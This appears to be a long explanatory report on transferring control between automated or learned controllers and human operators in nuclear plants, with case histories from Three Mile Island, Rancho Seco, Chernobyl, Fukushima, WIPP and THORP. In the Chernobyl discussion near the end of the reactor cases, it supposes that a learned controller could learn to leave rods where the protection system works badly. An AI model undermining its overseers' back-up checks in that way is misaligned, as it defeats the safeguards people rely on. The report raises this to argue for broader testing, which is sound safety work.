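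Whether the remedy still works depends on what the learned program does. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* distinguishes a program that tunes a PID controller from one that replaces it. If the program only tunes the controller, engineers can still use the formula, but they also have to apply it whenever the gain changes. For example, raising Kp from 2 to 3 when the error is 5 points would immediately move the valve by 5 points, unless I drops by the same amount.

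A learned controller that replaces PID may have no memory at all. It maps the present readings straight to a valve position, so if its training produced 55 percent for these readings, it will demand 55 percent however long the operator has been in charge. There is no I to reset. The designers can add a temporary offset instead:

u = learned output + b·(1 − t/T), with b = u_manual − learned output at the switch

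In the example b is −15. If T is three minutes, the first command is 40 percent and the offset then shrinks by 5 points a minute. During those three minutes, the valve isn't where the controller's training would have set it. If the level is falling fast and 55 percent is the right answer, the fade delays a necessary correction. Engineers therefore have to test the controller and the offset together. Another option is to train the controller to choose changes in valve position, such as "open by 1 point", so that it always starts from the valve's actual position.

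Other learned controllers do have memory, with hundreds or thousands of internal values summarizing recent readings. Many different sets of values might produce a command of 40 percent, but most would correspond to a history the plant never had, so the next few commands could be wrong even though the first was smooth. Clearing the memory has a similar drawback, because the controller then behaves as though the plant had just started up.

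Such a controller needs to keep running in the background during manual control, with its output disconnected. Its inputs must include the plant's real measurements and the valve positions the operator chose. If the software feeds it its own unused commands instead of those positions, its memory will contain, for example, a valve position of 55 percent when the real valve is at 40. Any gap that remains when the controller takes over can fade out as before.

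A smooth handover is easier to arrange when control passes from the machine to the operator, because the valve can stay where it is until the operator moves it. It is harder to tell the operator what the machine was doing. In a proportional-integral controller, the integral term, I, is a number that a display can show, and an operator who sees that it has climbed from 30 to 45 can tell that the controller has been compensating for something. An operator can't read the internal values of a neural network this way. Bye doesn't expect AI to explain its inner workings, but thinks it may be able to give the reasons behind its conclusions. In a handover, those reasons would be more useful than an account of the inner workings, provided they are the true ones.

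### Plant states outside the training data

A learned controller is shaped only by the situations in its training. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes learned controllers that positioned and shaped the plasma in a real fusion machine. The researchers varied the plasma's state at random during training, and they expect the controller to be robust only within the range of that variation.

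Conventional controllers also have a design range, but their behavior outside it is usually predictable. If the water level reads too high, a proportional-integral controller starts to close the valve, regardless of conditions elsewhere in the plant. An operator can foresee this response even when it is wrong, as it may be during the swell that follows a rise in steam demand. Training does not guarantee even the direction of a learned controller's response to conditions missing from its training data.

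A plant can enter a state that the controller's training barely covered, even when no single reading is extreme. Suppose the training included power levels from 20 to 100 percent and every normal feedwater temperature, but hardly ever high power with cold feedwater. If the feedwater heaters fail at full power, each reading is still within its training range, but the combination is new. A fallback trigger that checks readings one at a time would miss it.

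The obvious precaution is to make unfamiliar conditions a fallback trigger. Software can compare current readings with stored examples of normal operation and request a takeover when even the closest example is too different. But this leaves the plant's unusual behavior to operators whose manual skills may have faded during weeks of watching the controller handle ordinary conditions. A crew's success at planned handovers, such as those during start-up, would be weak evidence that it could manage these takeovers.

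An operator's intervention can also put the plant in a state unfamiliar to the controller. Controllers trained by trial and error learn mostly from the situations their own choices lead to. The rod-control study by Lee and colleagues used a different training method, but it suggests how narrow those choices can become. Its training examples were balanced across four families of rod movement, yet the finished model used a single group of rods in about 95 percent of runs. Suppose a controller kept learning from its own runs and always used one group. An operator takes over, inserts two groups to deal with a disturbance, and hands control back with the power exactly on target. The plant looks ready to the operator, but the controller may hardly ever have trained with the rods in that arrangement. This is an inference from how such controllers learn, and no reactor test described so far has examined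 it.

Grosvenor and colleagues argue against relying on the controller's own confidence to reveal the problem, because a learned model can be confidently wrong about conditions it has never seen. They cite earlier research which found that uncertainty estimates get worse when the data shift, which is when they are most needed. In their planned microreactor, the learned model would lose its influence in unfamiliar conditions, and a conventional protective system would drive the reactor towards a safe shutdown while alerting the human supervisor. Handing control to another machine first makes sense for a reactor with no crew on site, although somebody would still have to look after the reactor once it had shut down.

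### When most takeover requests are false

Even a good detector can produce mostly false takeover requests if excursions are rare. Suppose a plant has one excursion in every 10,000 hours of operation, a little over a year. The controller detects 99 percent of excursions, but in any hour without one, it has a 0.1 percent chance of requesting a takeover anyway.

Over 10,000 hours, the operator can expect 0.99 real requests and about 10 false ones:

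share of requests that are real = 0.99 / (0.99 + 10) ≈ 9 percent

A request arrives about every 38 days, and roughly ten out of eleven are false. Perfect detection would hardly change this, since still only about 9 percent of requests would be genuine. Only lowering the rate of false requests would make much difference.

| Chance of a false request per hour | False requests in 10,000 hours | Share of requests that are real |
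| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 100 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 91% |

These figures are invented, but a real controller may find it hard to reach even the second row, because software checks the plant far more often than once an hour. In the PUR-1 system, one detector compares each measurement with a prediction and flags a difference that would arise by chance only 5 percent of the time. If it made one independent check every second, it would raise about 180 false alarms an hour. Reducing the chance of a false alarm to 0.1 percent an hour would require a chance of about one in 3.6 million on each check. Theos and colleagues deal with this by adding a margin to the threshold and by counting alarms over time, so that a brief change of setpoint doesn't look like a lasting fault. However, counting alarms over time uses up part of the time available for a takeover.

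A stricter threshold also means that more real excursions go undetected. With 99 percent detection, one plant would miss an excursion about once in 114 years. If 94 reactors used the same controller and ran continuously, the fleet would miss one about every 15 months. The reactors might also miss excursions for the same reason, since every copy of the controller would have learned from the same data.

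The arithmetic applies to any alarm, whether or not a machine learned it, but learning adds doubt about the inputs. Detection rates are measured on known faults, and a detector may do much worse on faults that nobody thought to include. In what they call a sanity check, Grosvenor and colleagues trained an anomaly detector on normal traces from a microreactor and then inserted artificial disturbances in temperature readings, heat removal and power. The anomaly score rose during each disturbance and fell afterwards. But the same trained model gave markedly different results depending on how they calculated the score, which normal examples they used for comparison, and where they set the threshold. A figure such as "99 percent detection" therefore describes one particular set-up.

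If the controller and the detector share a model, an error in how it interprets the plant can affect both. The controller may choose the wrong action while the detector, for the same reason, registers nothing unusual. The 1 percent of excursions that the detector misses would then tend to be the ones the controller is also handling badly. A separate detector with its own instruments avoids much of this problem.

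### Retraining and the operators' expectations

People who work with a controller for months learn how far it usually opens a valve and how long it takes to respond, and they notice when something is wrong. Retraining the controller can suddenly make that knowledge out of date.

Developers have good reasons to retrain a model. Fuel burns up, pumps wear and instruments drift, so a model that fitted the plant last year may fit it less well now. One of Theos and colleagues' requirements for software that mirrors a reactor is that it be easy to update, and the methods they list include retraining and replacing models. "Continuous evolution" in the ADANES plan may refer to something similar.

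Suppose the old version of a controller reduced reactor power immediately when the plant lost one feedwater pump. The new version has learned to wait 20 seconds for the standby pump, which usually starts in time. Both versions keep the plant within its limits, and the new one loses less output. But an operator who expects an immediate power reduction sees nothing happen, concludes that the controller has failed and takes over before the 20 seconds are up. A change in the controller could also lead operators to take over too late, if they had learned to leave the old version alone for longer than is safe with the new one.

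Fallback triggers can go out of date in the same way. If the old version never opened a certain valve beyond 85 percent, a trigger set at 90 percent was a reasonable way to detect trouble. A new version that routinely opens the valve to 92 percent would set off that trigger in normal operation.

An unannounced change to a conventional controller's gain can surprise a crew as badly as retraining a learned controller can. But the engineer who changes the gain can name the setting and say what the change will do. Retraining may slightly change millions of numbers in a learned controller, and engineers can only find out the effect by running the new version and comparing it with the old one.

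Grosvenor and colleagues require a new version to preserve the abilities of the old one, and they check this by repeating earlier tests. Those tests would catch a controller that had become worse at its task, but could easily miss one that does the task differently. Lee and colleagues point out that several sequences of rod movements can produce the same change in power, and they count a run as a success if the final power is right. Under that test, a retrained model could switch from one group of rods to another and get the same score. But which rods have moved matters a good deal to the person who has to take over. A test for handovers would compare the two versions' actions as well as their results, and the crew would be told about the differences before the new version goes into service.

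### Confining the controller

Bye, who works on human-technology research at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, suggests that these problems are manageable because engineers can test a learned controller for its intended use if it has only a few inputs and outputs. He applies three questions that the NRC uses to define risk: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Limiting the controller's inputs and outputs and testing it address the first two. Back-up safety systems deal with the consequences if the controller fails anyway, so the claim that the plant is safe can rest on conventional equipment.

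On this view, the tank controller from the chemical industry might be acceptable in a nuclear plant. It would read a level and perhaps a flow, and move one valve. Bye adds that ordinary machine-learning programs can to some extent be shown to give the same output for the same input, so they can be tested much like other software. He is more doubtful about large language models, and about using AI in the emergency shutdown system itself. Participants in the NEA exercise reached the compatible conclusion that explaining an AI system's output was not enough where the safety stakes were high, and that independent layers of protection remained fundamental.

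PUR-1, a real reactor, physically confined the learned model's outputs. The model could move only one auxiliary rod, which had a small effect, and the reactor kept its own safety system. *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025) confines outputs with software in a simulated salt-cooled reactor. A program trained by reinforcement learning chooses a target for reactor power, and a separate program, called a reference governor, checks the target against the plant's limits before passing it on. A physical limit such as PUR-1's is harder to get around by mistake, but a reactor that has to follow changing demand needs a controller that can do more.

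Confinement helps with three of the four differences from conventional control. Limiting how fast the valve can move prevents most jumps when control is transferred. A controller with few inputs encounters fewer unfamiliar states, and engineers can repeat the whole set of tests after retraining. Confinement does little to reduce the fourth problem, false takeover requests, although a back-up system makes a missed excursion less dangerous.

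Bye's argument is also weaker for larger controllers. A controller with two inputs, each divided into 100 steps, has 10,000 input combinations, and a computer can test them all. Ten inputs give 10^20 combinations, too many for any computer to test. If the controller has memory, the order of the readings matters as well. Bye's argument is therefore convincing for a controller that runs a single valve or pump, but much less so for a program that supervises a whole plant.

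Testing by sample also has limits. Bye writes that nuclear process control requires failure rates of around one in a million, but doesn't say whether he means per hour or per use. The model that Lee and colleagues trained had no errors above 10 percent in 2,000 test runs. By the usual statistical rule, this result shows with 95 percent confidence that the true rate of such errors is below 3/2,000, or about one in 670. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million runs without such an error. A simulator could perform that many, but the result would hold only for the simulated conditions, which here excluded sensor faults.

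Isolation can itself create a handover problem. PUR-1's control system sends measurements to the outside computers and gets nothing back, so it would detect the auxiliary rod only through the rod's effect on the reactor. When Theos and colleagues measured that effect, the operator moved the reactor's own rods to cancel it out. If an automatic rod controller did the same during normal operation, it and the auxiliary rod would work against each other, like the pressurizer's heaters and spray, even though both remained confined.

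Bye leaves open how to tell when a system is confined, and warns about hidden links, including faults that maintenance introduces into a plant long before they cause trouble. The Arkansas reactor had a hidden link in 2010. Its rod controller was conventional and did one simple job, but the neutron reading it was supposed to use falsely showed a drop in power.

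## What have failed handovers done in reactors?

At Arkansas Nuclear One, the protection system ended a confused handover in under a minute. Four other reactor events lasted much longer. Three of them wrecked a reactor core: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. The fourth, at Rancho Seco in California in 1985, did far less damage but shows the handover most clearly. All four involved conventional automation rather than a learned controller.

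Investigators rarely write detailed reports about handovers that go well, so these cases can show how a failed handover does harm but not how often handovers fail. It is also fairer to blame a handover only for harm that would not have happened if control had passed properly, rather than for everything that came after it.

### Three Mile Island: operators cut back the emergency cooling

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania was running at 97 percent power when its feedwater pumps stopped, 36 seconds after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979. With less heat leaving the reactor, the coolant pressure rose, and a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened to let steam out. The reactor shut down automatically eight seconds into the accident. The valve should have closed five seconds later, but it stuck open, and coolant escaped through it for more than two hours.

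A light on the control panel showed that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off. The operators took this to mean that the valve had shut.

About two minutes into the accident, falling pressure automatically started two high-pressure injection pumps, which sent about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor system. The reactor needed this water for cooling. About two and a half minutes later, an operator named Edward Frederick took over from the automation, stopping one pump and cutting the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

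The automation had started the pumps because pressure was low, but the operators judged the amount of water by its level in the pressurizer, which was rising. Normally a high level means plenty of water. In this accident, water was flowing towards the open valve at the top of the pressurizer, and steam forming in the reactor soon pushed up more, so the level rose while the reactor was running out of water. The operators' training had taught them not to let the system "go solid", which means filling it completely with water and losing the cushion of steam that makes pressure easy to control. Frederick later testified that the rising level had convinced him the injection was excessive.

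Other signs pointed to a leak. At 4:11 an alarm indicated that water was collecting at the bottom of the containment building. The drain pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F, and one procedure listed 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. But a small leak had kept that pipe hot for some time before the accident, so the crew dismissed the reading. They stopped the loss of coolant at 6:22 by closing a backup valve, but took almost another hour to turn the injection pumps back up. By 6:48 up to two-thirds of the core may have been above the water.

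In this case the operators had the task, the authority, working pumps and enough time, but they lacked a correct picture of the reactor. This matches an unsafe action that Mascherona and colleagues list, in which a person takes over without a trigger and without knowing the state of the process.

The handover was one reason the stuck relief valve led to core damage. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that, even with the valve stuck open, the core would have escaped damage if the operators had not cut back the injection. The core would also have escaped damage if, for example, the relief valve had closed properly or the crew had shut the backup valve early. The training and the misleading light explain why the operators acted as they did, and another crew with the same training might well have done the same.

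In a second failure that morning, closed valves kept emergency feedwater from reaching the steam generators for eight minutes, until an operator noticed and opened them. Investigators never established how the valves came to be closed, but they found that the delay had no significant effect on the outcome.

Witnesses also gave different accounts of why the crew closed the backup valve. The reactor manufacturer's representative recalled asking about the valve during a telephone conference. Frederick testified once that a supervisor from the next shift had suggested closing it, and another time that the crew could think of nothing else to try. If they closed it only because they had run out of ideas, they stopped the leak before they knew about it.

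### Rancho Seco: control-room switches that no longer worked

Rancho Seco had the same kind of integrated control system (ICS) as the Arkansas reactor. On 26 December 1985, the system lost its internal power while the plant was running at 76 percent power. An investigation team described what followed, almost second by second, in the NRC's *Loss of Integrated Control System Power and Overcooling Transient at Rancho Seco*, published two months later.

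The trouble started in a device that monitored the system's power supply. A bad wiring connection and a weakness in the device's design probably caused it to trip two switches and cut the power completely. Its designers meant it to do this whenever the voltage strayed too far, because they thought a complete loss of power would be more predictable than a partial one.

The effect on the valves was indeed predictable. The ICS positioned each valve with a signal between −10 and +10 volts:

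valve opening = (signal + 10) / 20

With no power the signal was zero, so all of these valves went to half open. The designers had considered this less disruptive than opening or closing them fully. But the steam valves should have been shut. The main feedwater pumps also slowed until they delivered no water. The reactor first overheated and tripped. It then produced only decay heat, while the open steam valves and too much auxiliary feedwater cooled it much too fast.

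The manual controls in the control room ran on the same power supply. The operators were therefore responsible for taking over eight valves that they could not move from the control room.

| Time | What happened | Who controlled the steam and feedwater valves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 04:13:47 | The ICS lost power | Nobody |
| 04:14:03 | The protection system tripped the reactor on high pressure | Nobody |
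| About 04:14:30 | Operators found that they could not move the valves and began sending staff to close them by hand | Nobody |
| About 04:16 | An operator realized that the ICS had lost power | Nobody |
| 04:23 | Staff finished shutting off the steam valves | Staff at the valves controlled the steam, but not yet the feedwater |
| 04:29:40 | One auxiliary feedwater valve broke and reopened | Nobody controlled that valve |
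| 04:33:20 | A second worker fully closed the other feedwater valve | Staff controlled one feedwater valve of the two |
| 04:40 | A supervisor found the two tripped switches and restored power | The control room |

False beliefs slowed the recovery. The worker at the feedwater valves thought he had closed the first one completely, but it was still partly open. He closed the second one completely, but he saw half an inch of clean valve stem and concluded that it was only 80 percent shut. He forced it with a wrench, which broke the hand mechanism, and the valve sprang open. A colleague in the control room told him to close another valve further along the pipe. That valve had seized because nobody had maintained it since the plant began operating.

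Meanwhile, several people had inspected the ICS cabinet without noticing that its two power switches were off. When the supervisor reset them, the valves received a signal to open fully, apparently because the modules that stored their manual settings had restarted at the wrong value. The operators quickly shut the valves from the control room. A matched transfer prevents this kind of jump when control returns.

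The crew also lost a pump in a second, smaller handover. The safety system had automatically closed the pipe between this pump and its usual water tank. To draw the tank down, an operator closed the pump's only other supply, forgetting that the pipe from the tank was already shut. The pump ran dry and was destroyed, and about 450 gallons of contaminated water spilled onto the floor, with no significant release outside.

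The reactor coolant cooled by 180°F in 26 minutes. Rapid cooling is dangerous because it can crack a steel reactor vessel that is still under high pressure. The NRC team judged that the vessel would have been seriously threatened only if the temperature had quickly fallen another 215°F while the pressure stayed high. The team considered the event important because of what further errors or failures might have done.

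Once the operators could use their switches again, they closed the last open valve and the cooling stopped, which is direct evidence that the missing control had kept the event going. The team blamed the operators less than weaknesses in the ICS and the equipment it controlled, which it named as the fundamental causes. It found that the owner and the NRC had largely known about these weaknesses. The plant had lost ICS power in a similar way in January 1979. The reactor's manufacturer had supplied guidance for such a failure, but the owner left it out of the plant's emergency procedures, apparently because it did not consider one credible.

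The operators missed two opportunities. They could have closed the steam valves without ICS power from a panel outside the control room, but their training had presented that panel as something to use after a fire. Their procedures also required them to stop the auxiliary feedwater pumps if they could not close the valves. They left the pumps running, partly because they feared the pumps would not restart, and then did not watch the water level closely enough to notice one steam generator overflowing. It helped that twelve people were on shift, although the rules required only seven. With seven, they would have had to close the valves one group after another.

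### Chernobyl: power collapsed during a change of regulator

Early on 26 April 1986, the crew of Chernobyl's Unit 4 was reducing the reactor's power to test whether a turbine could keep supplying the coolant pumps with electricity as it slowed down. The reactor had local automatic regulators, which used detectors inside the core, and global ones, which used detectors outside it. At low power, only the outside detectors were useful.

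At 00:28, with the reactor producing about 500 megawatts of heat, control moved from the local regulators to a global one. Power then fell to 30 megawatts. By one reconstruction, one global regulator was disconnected and another did not engage because an imbalance, presumably between the signals it had to match, was too large. That left neither the old regulator nor the new one controlling the power. The transfer between machines became a handover to people when the operators had to raise the power by hand.

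Investigators' first international report, in 1986, blamed an operator. The IAEA's safety advisers revised this in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), writing that recent evidence suggested "no operator error as such". A Soviet commission had described the cause as unknown. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer in charge of the test, told the advisers that the control system had not worked properly. Other staff later said that Dyatlov had ordered power below the planned 700 megawatts in the first place, which he denied.

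After the power collapsed, xenon built up and absorbed neutrons, so the operators had to withdraw more control rods to bring the power back to about 200 megawatts. By 01:00 the core held the equivalent of fewer than 15 standard rods, the required minimum. The operators probably did not know the figure. The equipment that calculated it was about 50 metres from their console, took 10 to 15 minutes for each calculation, and became unreliable that night. They also thought the minimum was meant to keep power even across the core, and did not know that the reactor's stability depended on it.

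With so few rods in the core, two features of the design became dangerous. Water in this type of reactor absorbs some neutrons, so when it boils away the chain reaction can speed up and make more steam. Other effects normally outweigh this one, but that night they did not.

The other danger was the design of the rods. Each rod had a length of graphite hanging below its absorbing part, and graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water. When a rod was fully withdrawn, 1.25 metres of water lay beneath the graphite. A rod took 18 seconds to insert fully, and as it started down, the graphite pushed this water out and strengthened the reaction at the bottom of the core before the absorber arrived.

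The test at Chernobyl began at 01:23:04. About 36 seconds later the crew started an emergency shutdown, and a surge of power destroyed the reactor. The IAEA's advisers concluded that the shutdown may well have been the decisive factor. The protection system apparently set off the explosion, whereas the one at Arkansas ended the trouble there.

The failed transfer helped to put the Chernobyl reactor in a dangerous state, but the reactor's design made that state explosive, so it would be wrong to call Chernobyl a handover accident. If the new regulator had engaged, power would have stayed higher and the operators would probably have withdrawn fewer rods. But according to the Soviet reports, the number of rods had already been below the minimum for several hours on the previous day. The crew could also have called off the test during the 55 minutes between the power collapse and its start. The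 advisers listed other events that could have caused almost the same accident without any trouble with a regulator, such as a pump failure or a burst fuel channel.

Experts still disagreed about the last seconds. The advisers thought the slowing pumps had let more steam form, which at least partly caused the surge. In Nuclear Engineering International, Dyatlov replied that the flow had fallen by only 10 percent and that the automatic regulator had kept the power from rising. He had gone to prison for his part in the accident, so he had a strong interest in blaming the shutdown rods. But if he was right, the regulator was controlling the power until the shutdown, and the gap that opened at 00:28 had closed long before.

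A slower failure of responsibility may have mattered more. Engineers discovered the problem with the rods at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. The reactor's chief designers told the other plants that they intended to restrict how far operators could withdraw the rods, but nobody imposed the restrictions, and the plants kept running without them for three years. The foreword to the advisers' report lists a lack of clear lines of responsibility among the critical factors in the accident.

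### Fukushima Daiichi: a cooling system that had switched itself off

Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi had an isolation condenser, which can cool a reactor without pumps. Steam rises from the reactor into tubes that run through a tank of cold water, condenses there and flows back down by gravity. The condenser works only if the valves in its pipes are open, even though it is often called a passive system.

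The reactors at Fukushima Dai-ichi shut down automatically when the earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March 2011. The site lost its outside electricity and diesel generators took over, according to the *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* by TEPCO, the plant's owner. A few minutes later, the isolation condenser started automatically. It cooled the reactor faster than the procedures allowed, so the operators took control and used one of its valves to switch it on and off. That handover went well, and *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, a chapter of the Japanese government's investigation, reports that the control-room crews, the site's emergency centre and head office all expected to bring the reactors safely to cold shutdown.

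The first tsunami wave arrived about 41 minutes after the earthquake, and flooding cut off the AC and battery power in Unit 1. The condenser had a circuit that closed its valves if one of its pipes broke, to keep the reactor from losing water. When the circuit lost power, it responded as if a pipe had broken. The Science Council of Japan (2017) estimates that the valves closed almost completely and that the condenser did not work from then on.

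In the blackout, closing the valves disabled the one cooling system that didn't need pumps, although closing them is a sensible response to a broken pipe. The operators could no longer see the valves' positions or move them from the control room, so neither they nor the automation controlled the cooling.

Many people on the site wrongly believed that this condenser was cooling the reactor, and the emergency centre assumed so for hours. The Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations' *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (2011) lists this misjudgment first among the problems in the plant's response. The centre depended on spoken reports, which one person received from the crew and another announced by microphone, while staff wrote the main figures on whiteboards. This system could spread reports quickly but did nothing to check whether they were correct.

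At 18:18 some battery power returned, and the crew opened two of the condenser's valves. They saw steam, a sign that the condenser was removing heat, but the steam soon stopped and they closed one valve again at 18:25. The emergency centre apparently never got a clear account of the closure. Its staff kept relying on the condenser for cooling after it had stopped working, much like an operator who wrongly assumes that a feedwater controller is still in automatic.

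How much this misjudgment contributed to the accident is uncertain. According to TEPCO's computer analysis, the water had already fallen to the top of the fuel by 17:46, half an hour before the crew reopened the valves. If so, closing one of them at 18:25 cannot have started the damage. TEPCO has an interest in that conclusion, but the Science Council's estimate that the condenser had stopped much earlier also supports it.

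Only the roughly two hours before 17:46 therefore mattered. Staff who knew that the condenser had failed would still have needed another way to cool the reactor. Some of the closed valves were inside the containment, where nobody could reach them, and pumping in water from outside meant finding a pump that could work without the plant's electricity. A correct diagnosis would have given the staff a reason to start on this sooner, but might not have saved the core. Units 2 and 3 had other emergency cooling systems that ran for much longer, and their cores melted too, so the loss of power is more to blame than the failure to diagnose the condenser.

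Japan's parliamentary inquiry thought the earthquake might have caused a small coolant leak in Unit 1 before the tsunami arrived, which would be a second cause of the water loss. The Nuclear Regulation Authority re-examined this possibility, along with the condenser's operation, in its *Analysis of the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident* (2014) and did not support the leak theory.

### Where learned controllers differ

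Much of what went wrong in these events lay outside the controllers' rules. A power supply failed, valves stuck or shut, instruments gave misleading readings, and operators did not know what the automation had already done. A learned controller depends on the same equipment and people, so it faces almost the same problems.

Rancho Seco is the closest match to an AI that would run a whole plant. The NRC team compared its integrated control system with the separate reactor, feedwater and steam controllers used at other plants. When one separate controller fails, the others keep working and tend to steady the plant, but when an integrated controller fails, the operators may have to take over everything at once. They face the same task whether engineers wrote the failed controller's rules or a computer learned them. Manual controls with their own power supply help, as do valves that default to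 safe positions in a failure.

Three Mile Island is harder to apply to AI. The operators were wrong to override the automation, which followed a simple rule of adding water when the pressure was too low. Engineers could explain in advance why that rule was safe. There may be no such justification for what a learned controller does in unfamiliar conditions, so an operator who overrides it could be right. The accident is better evidence for giving operators a direct measurement of what matters, which at Three Mile Island was the amount of water over the core, than for preventing them from overriding automation.

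None of the four cases shows how a learned controller fails when conditions differ from its training, or how a crew copes when retraining changes the controller's behaviour. In all four, investigators could explain afterwards what the automation did. The half-open valves at Rancho Seco were caused by a signal of zero volts, and the closed ones at Fukushima by a circuit that responded to lost power as if a pipe had broken. Engineers can rewrite rules like these once they find them. They might have a full record of a learned controller's inputs and commands and still not know which part of it to change.

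Chernobyl also shows a weakness in Bye's argument that conventional back-up systems can make a confined learned controller acceptable. The shutdown rods were a conventional back-up, and they failed because of where earlier control actions had left them. Unless its training penalized it, a controller trained to hold power steady could in principle learn to leave a plant's rods in a position from which the protection system works badly. No known controller has done this, and most reactors do not have rods that speed up the reaction as they enter the core. To rule it out, though, engineers would have to test the back-up from every state in which the controller could leave the plant, not just on its own.

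## How do radiation exposure, containment and waste come to be left uncontrolled?

In each of the four reactor accidents, the crew knew within minutes that something was wrong, even if they misjudged what it was. At the Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) at Sellafield in north-west England, a broken pipe leaked dissolved nuclear fuel for about eight months before anyone found it.

Control of radiation doses, containment and waste is easier to lose than control of reactor power. One crew controls reactor power from one room, and a mistake usually shows on the meters quickly. The other duties are split among radiation protection staff, ventilation engineers, laboratory chemists, maintenance teams and outside contractors, who may have different managers and work different shifts. Problems also take longer to detect, because a laboratory can take hours to analyse a water sample and nuclear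 material accountants can take weeks to establish that some material is missing.

Controlling radiation exposure, containment and waste is often part of another job. A technician who changes a filter also has to keep the dust inside it, and a worker who packs waste also decides which materials end up together in a drum. If a machine or another team takes over the main job, it may not take on the attached duty. The omission may not affect production at first, because a plant can keep running with a leak behind a concrete wall.

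### A monitor that closes a valve

A radiation monitor that closes a discharge valve, like the one in the earlier waste-water example, works only if the valve closes before the contaminated water reaches it. If the monitor takes 10 seconds to respond and the valve takes another 20 to close, water moving at half a metre a second travels 15 metres in that time, so the valve must be at least 15 metres downstream of the monitor.

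Staff may bypass the monitor because it has failed or needs calibration. They may need only one switch to do this, but somebody then has to measure the radioactivity, compare it with the limit, close the valve if necessary and check that it has closed. Suppose the pipe carries 12 cubic metres an hour. If the monitor is working, about 100 litres of contaminated water pass it before the valve closes, and all of it stays in the pipe. If a person instead takes a sample every hour, and the laboratory needs half an hour to analyse it, up to 18 cubic metres can pass before anyone knows the water is contaminated.

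It is safer to collect the water in a tank, sample it and release it only after the result arrives. The person then no longer has to act before the water escapes, but the plant loses its protection against an unrepresentative sample or a wrongly opened valve. A second person can check the sample and the valve.

Three accidents show how such duties get lost. They involved people, organisations and conventional automation, but not AI. The first began with a barrier much like this one, but it controlled air instead of water.

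### Waste Isolation Pilot Plant: an automatic switch that needed a person

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in New Mexico stores waste containing plutonium and similar elements in a salt bed 2,150 feet underground. At the time, large fans normally blew the mine's air out unfiltered. If a monitor near the waste detected radioactive dust, the ventilation was supposed to switch automatically to a smaller fan that drew the air through filters.

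Late on 14 February 2014, a drum of waste released plutonium and americium into the mine. The monitor raised its high alarm at 23:14, with a reading of 332, above the set limit of 50. As designed, the large fan stopped and the small one started. But the small fan could not draw air properly until somebody opened a damper, an adjustable flap at its inlet.

According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Radiological Release Event at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2014), this damper once opened automatically. About ten years before the accident, salt and moisture began to ruin its flow sensor, and the site started sending an operator to open it by hand. The written procedures never included this manual step.

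The shift manager happened to be nearby because a guard had reported a green flash and arcing noises at the electrical yard. He heard the fan start, knew the damper had to be open, and opened it. The investigators say filtered flow began 56 seconds after the alarm, but their chronology puts his radio call about the damper at 23:24, ten minutes after the alarm. Either way, the speed of the response owed a lot to luck. Switching to filtered flow also required an underground air regulator to be closed, and its remote control had been broken for about a year. Workers had closed it by hand before leaving the mine that afternoon, out of unwritten habit.

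Some air still got around the filters. A duct let the fans bypass them when filtering was unnecessary, and the two large dampers in that duct leaked even when closed. The investigators calculated a design leakage of 225 cubic feet a minute, compared with a total flow of about 60,000:

share of air bypassing the filters = 225 / 60,000 ≈ 0.4 percent

In tests, each of the last two filter stages let through no more than 0.05 percent of particles, so together they should have passed about one particle in 4 million. If the dust was evenly mixed in the air, roughly 15,000 times as much dust went around these filters as through them. Air samples suggest that the filters caught about 99.5 percent of the radioactive material, which would fit a leak slightly larger than the design figure. The dampers were badly corroded, and nobody had measured their actual leakage.

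The radiation protection staff did not know that the dampers could leak, so they had little reason to check the air beyond the filters quickly. They were also used to treating alarms as faults. At 23:42 the operator in the monitoring room disabled the only monitor working underground because it indicated a malfunction. A second monitor had worked for only three days since September. Both monitors were in the lowest safety class, so staff could take them out of service without approval from the site's nuclear safety experts.

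The operator could not reach the technician on call. The radiation control manager misunderstood what the operator told him and decided to wait for the morning shift before bringing in technicians. At 07:15 a filter used to sample the air leaving the mine showed heavy contamination. By then the night staff had gone home without a contamination check and the day staff had arrived. Two hours later, a sample taken beyond the main filters showed that some of the material had reached the open air. At 09:34, more than ten hours after the alarm, managers told everyone to stay indoors.

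The automation, with help from the shift manager, dealt with most of the containment problem, but for ten hours nobody controlled the exposure of people on the surface. By 28 March, tests had found low levels of internal contamination in 21 people, though *Analysis of a Radioactive Release in a Nuclear Waste Disposal Facility* reports that none received a recordable dose. A larger release could have had a worse outcome, because the delay did not depend on the size of the release.

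The release itself came from an earlier failure at another site. In a second investigation, the U.S. Department of Energy found that organic material had reacted with nitrate salts in a drum processed by Los Alamos National Laboratory in December 2013. The people who controlled what went into the drum were hundreds of kilometres from those who had to deal with the result, and the mistake took weeks to show.

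### THORP: a leak recorded in several places

THORP dissolved used reactor fuel in nitric acid to recover its uranium and plutonium. The liquid then went to a tank in a sealed, steel-lined cell. The tank hung from the ceiling so that staff could weigh it, but it swayed whenever its contents were stirred, and eventually a feed pipe broke from fatigue. The liquid was too radioactive for anyone to enter the cell and look.

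When a camera revealed the leak on 20 April 2005, about 83 cubic metres of liquid had collected on the floor. Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed*, which summarises the British regulator's investigation, reports that it contained about 22 tonnes of nuclear fuel, including around 160 kilograms of plutonium. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005), based on the operating company's inquiry, gives 19 tonnes. The liquid normally held about 250 grams of uranium per litre, so 83 cubic metres would contain about 21 tonnes, which is close to both figures.

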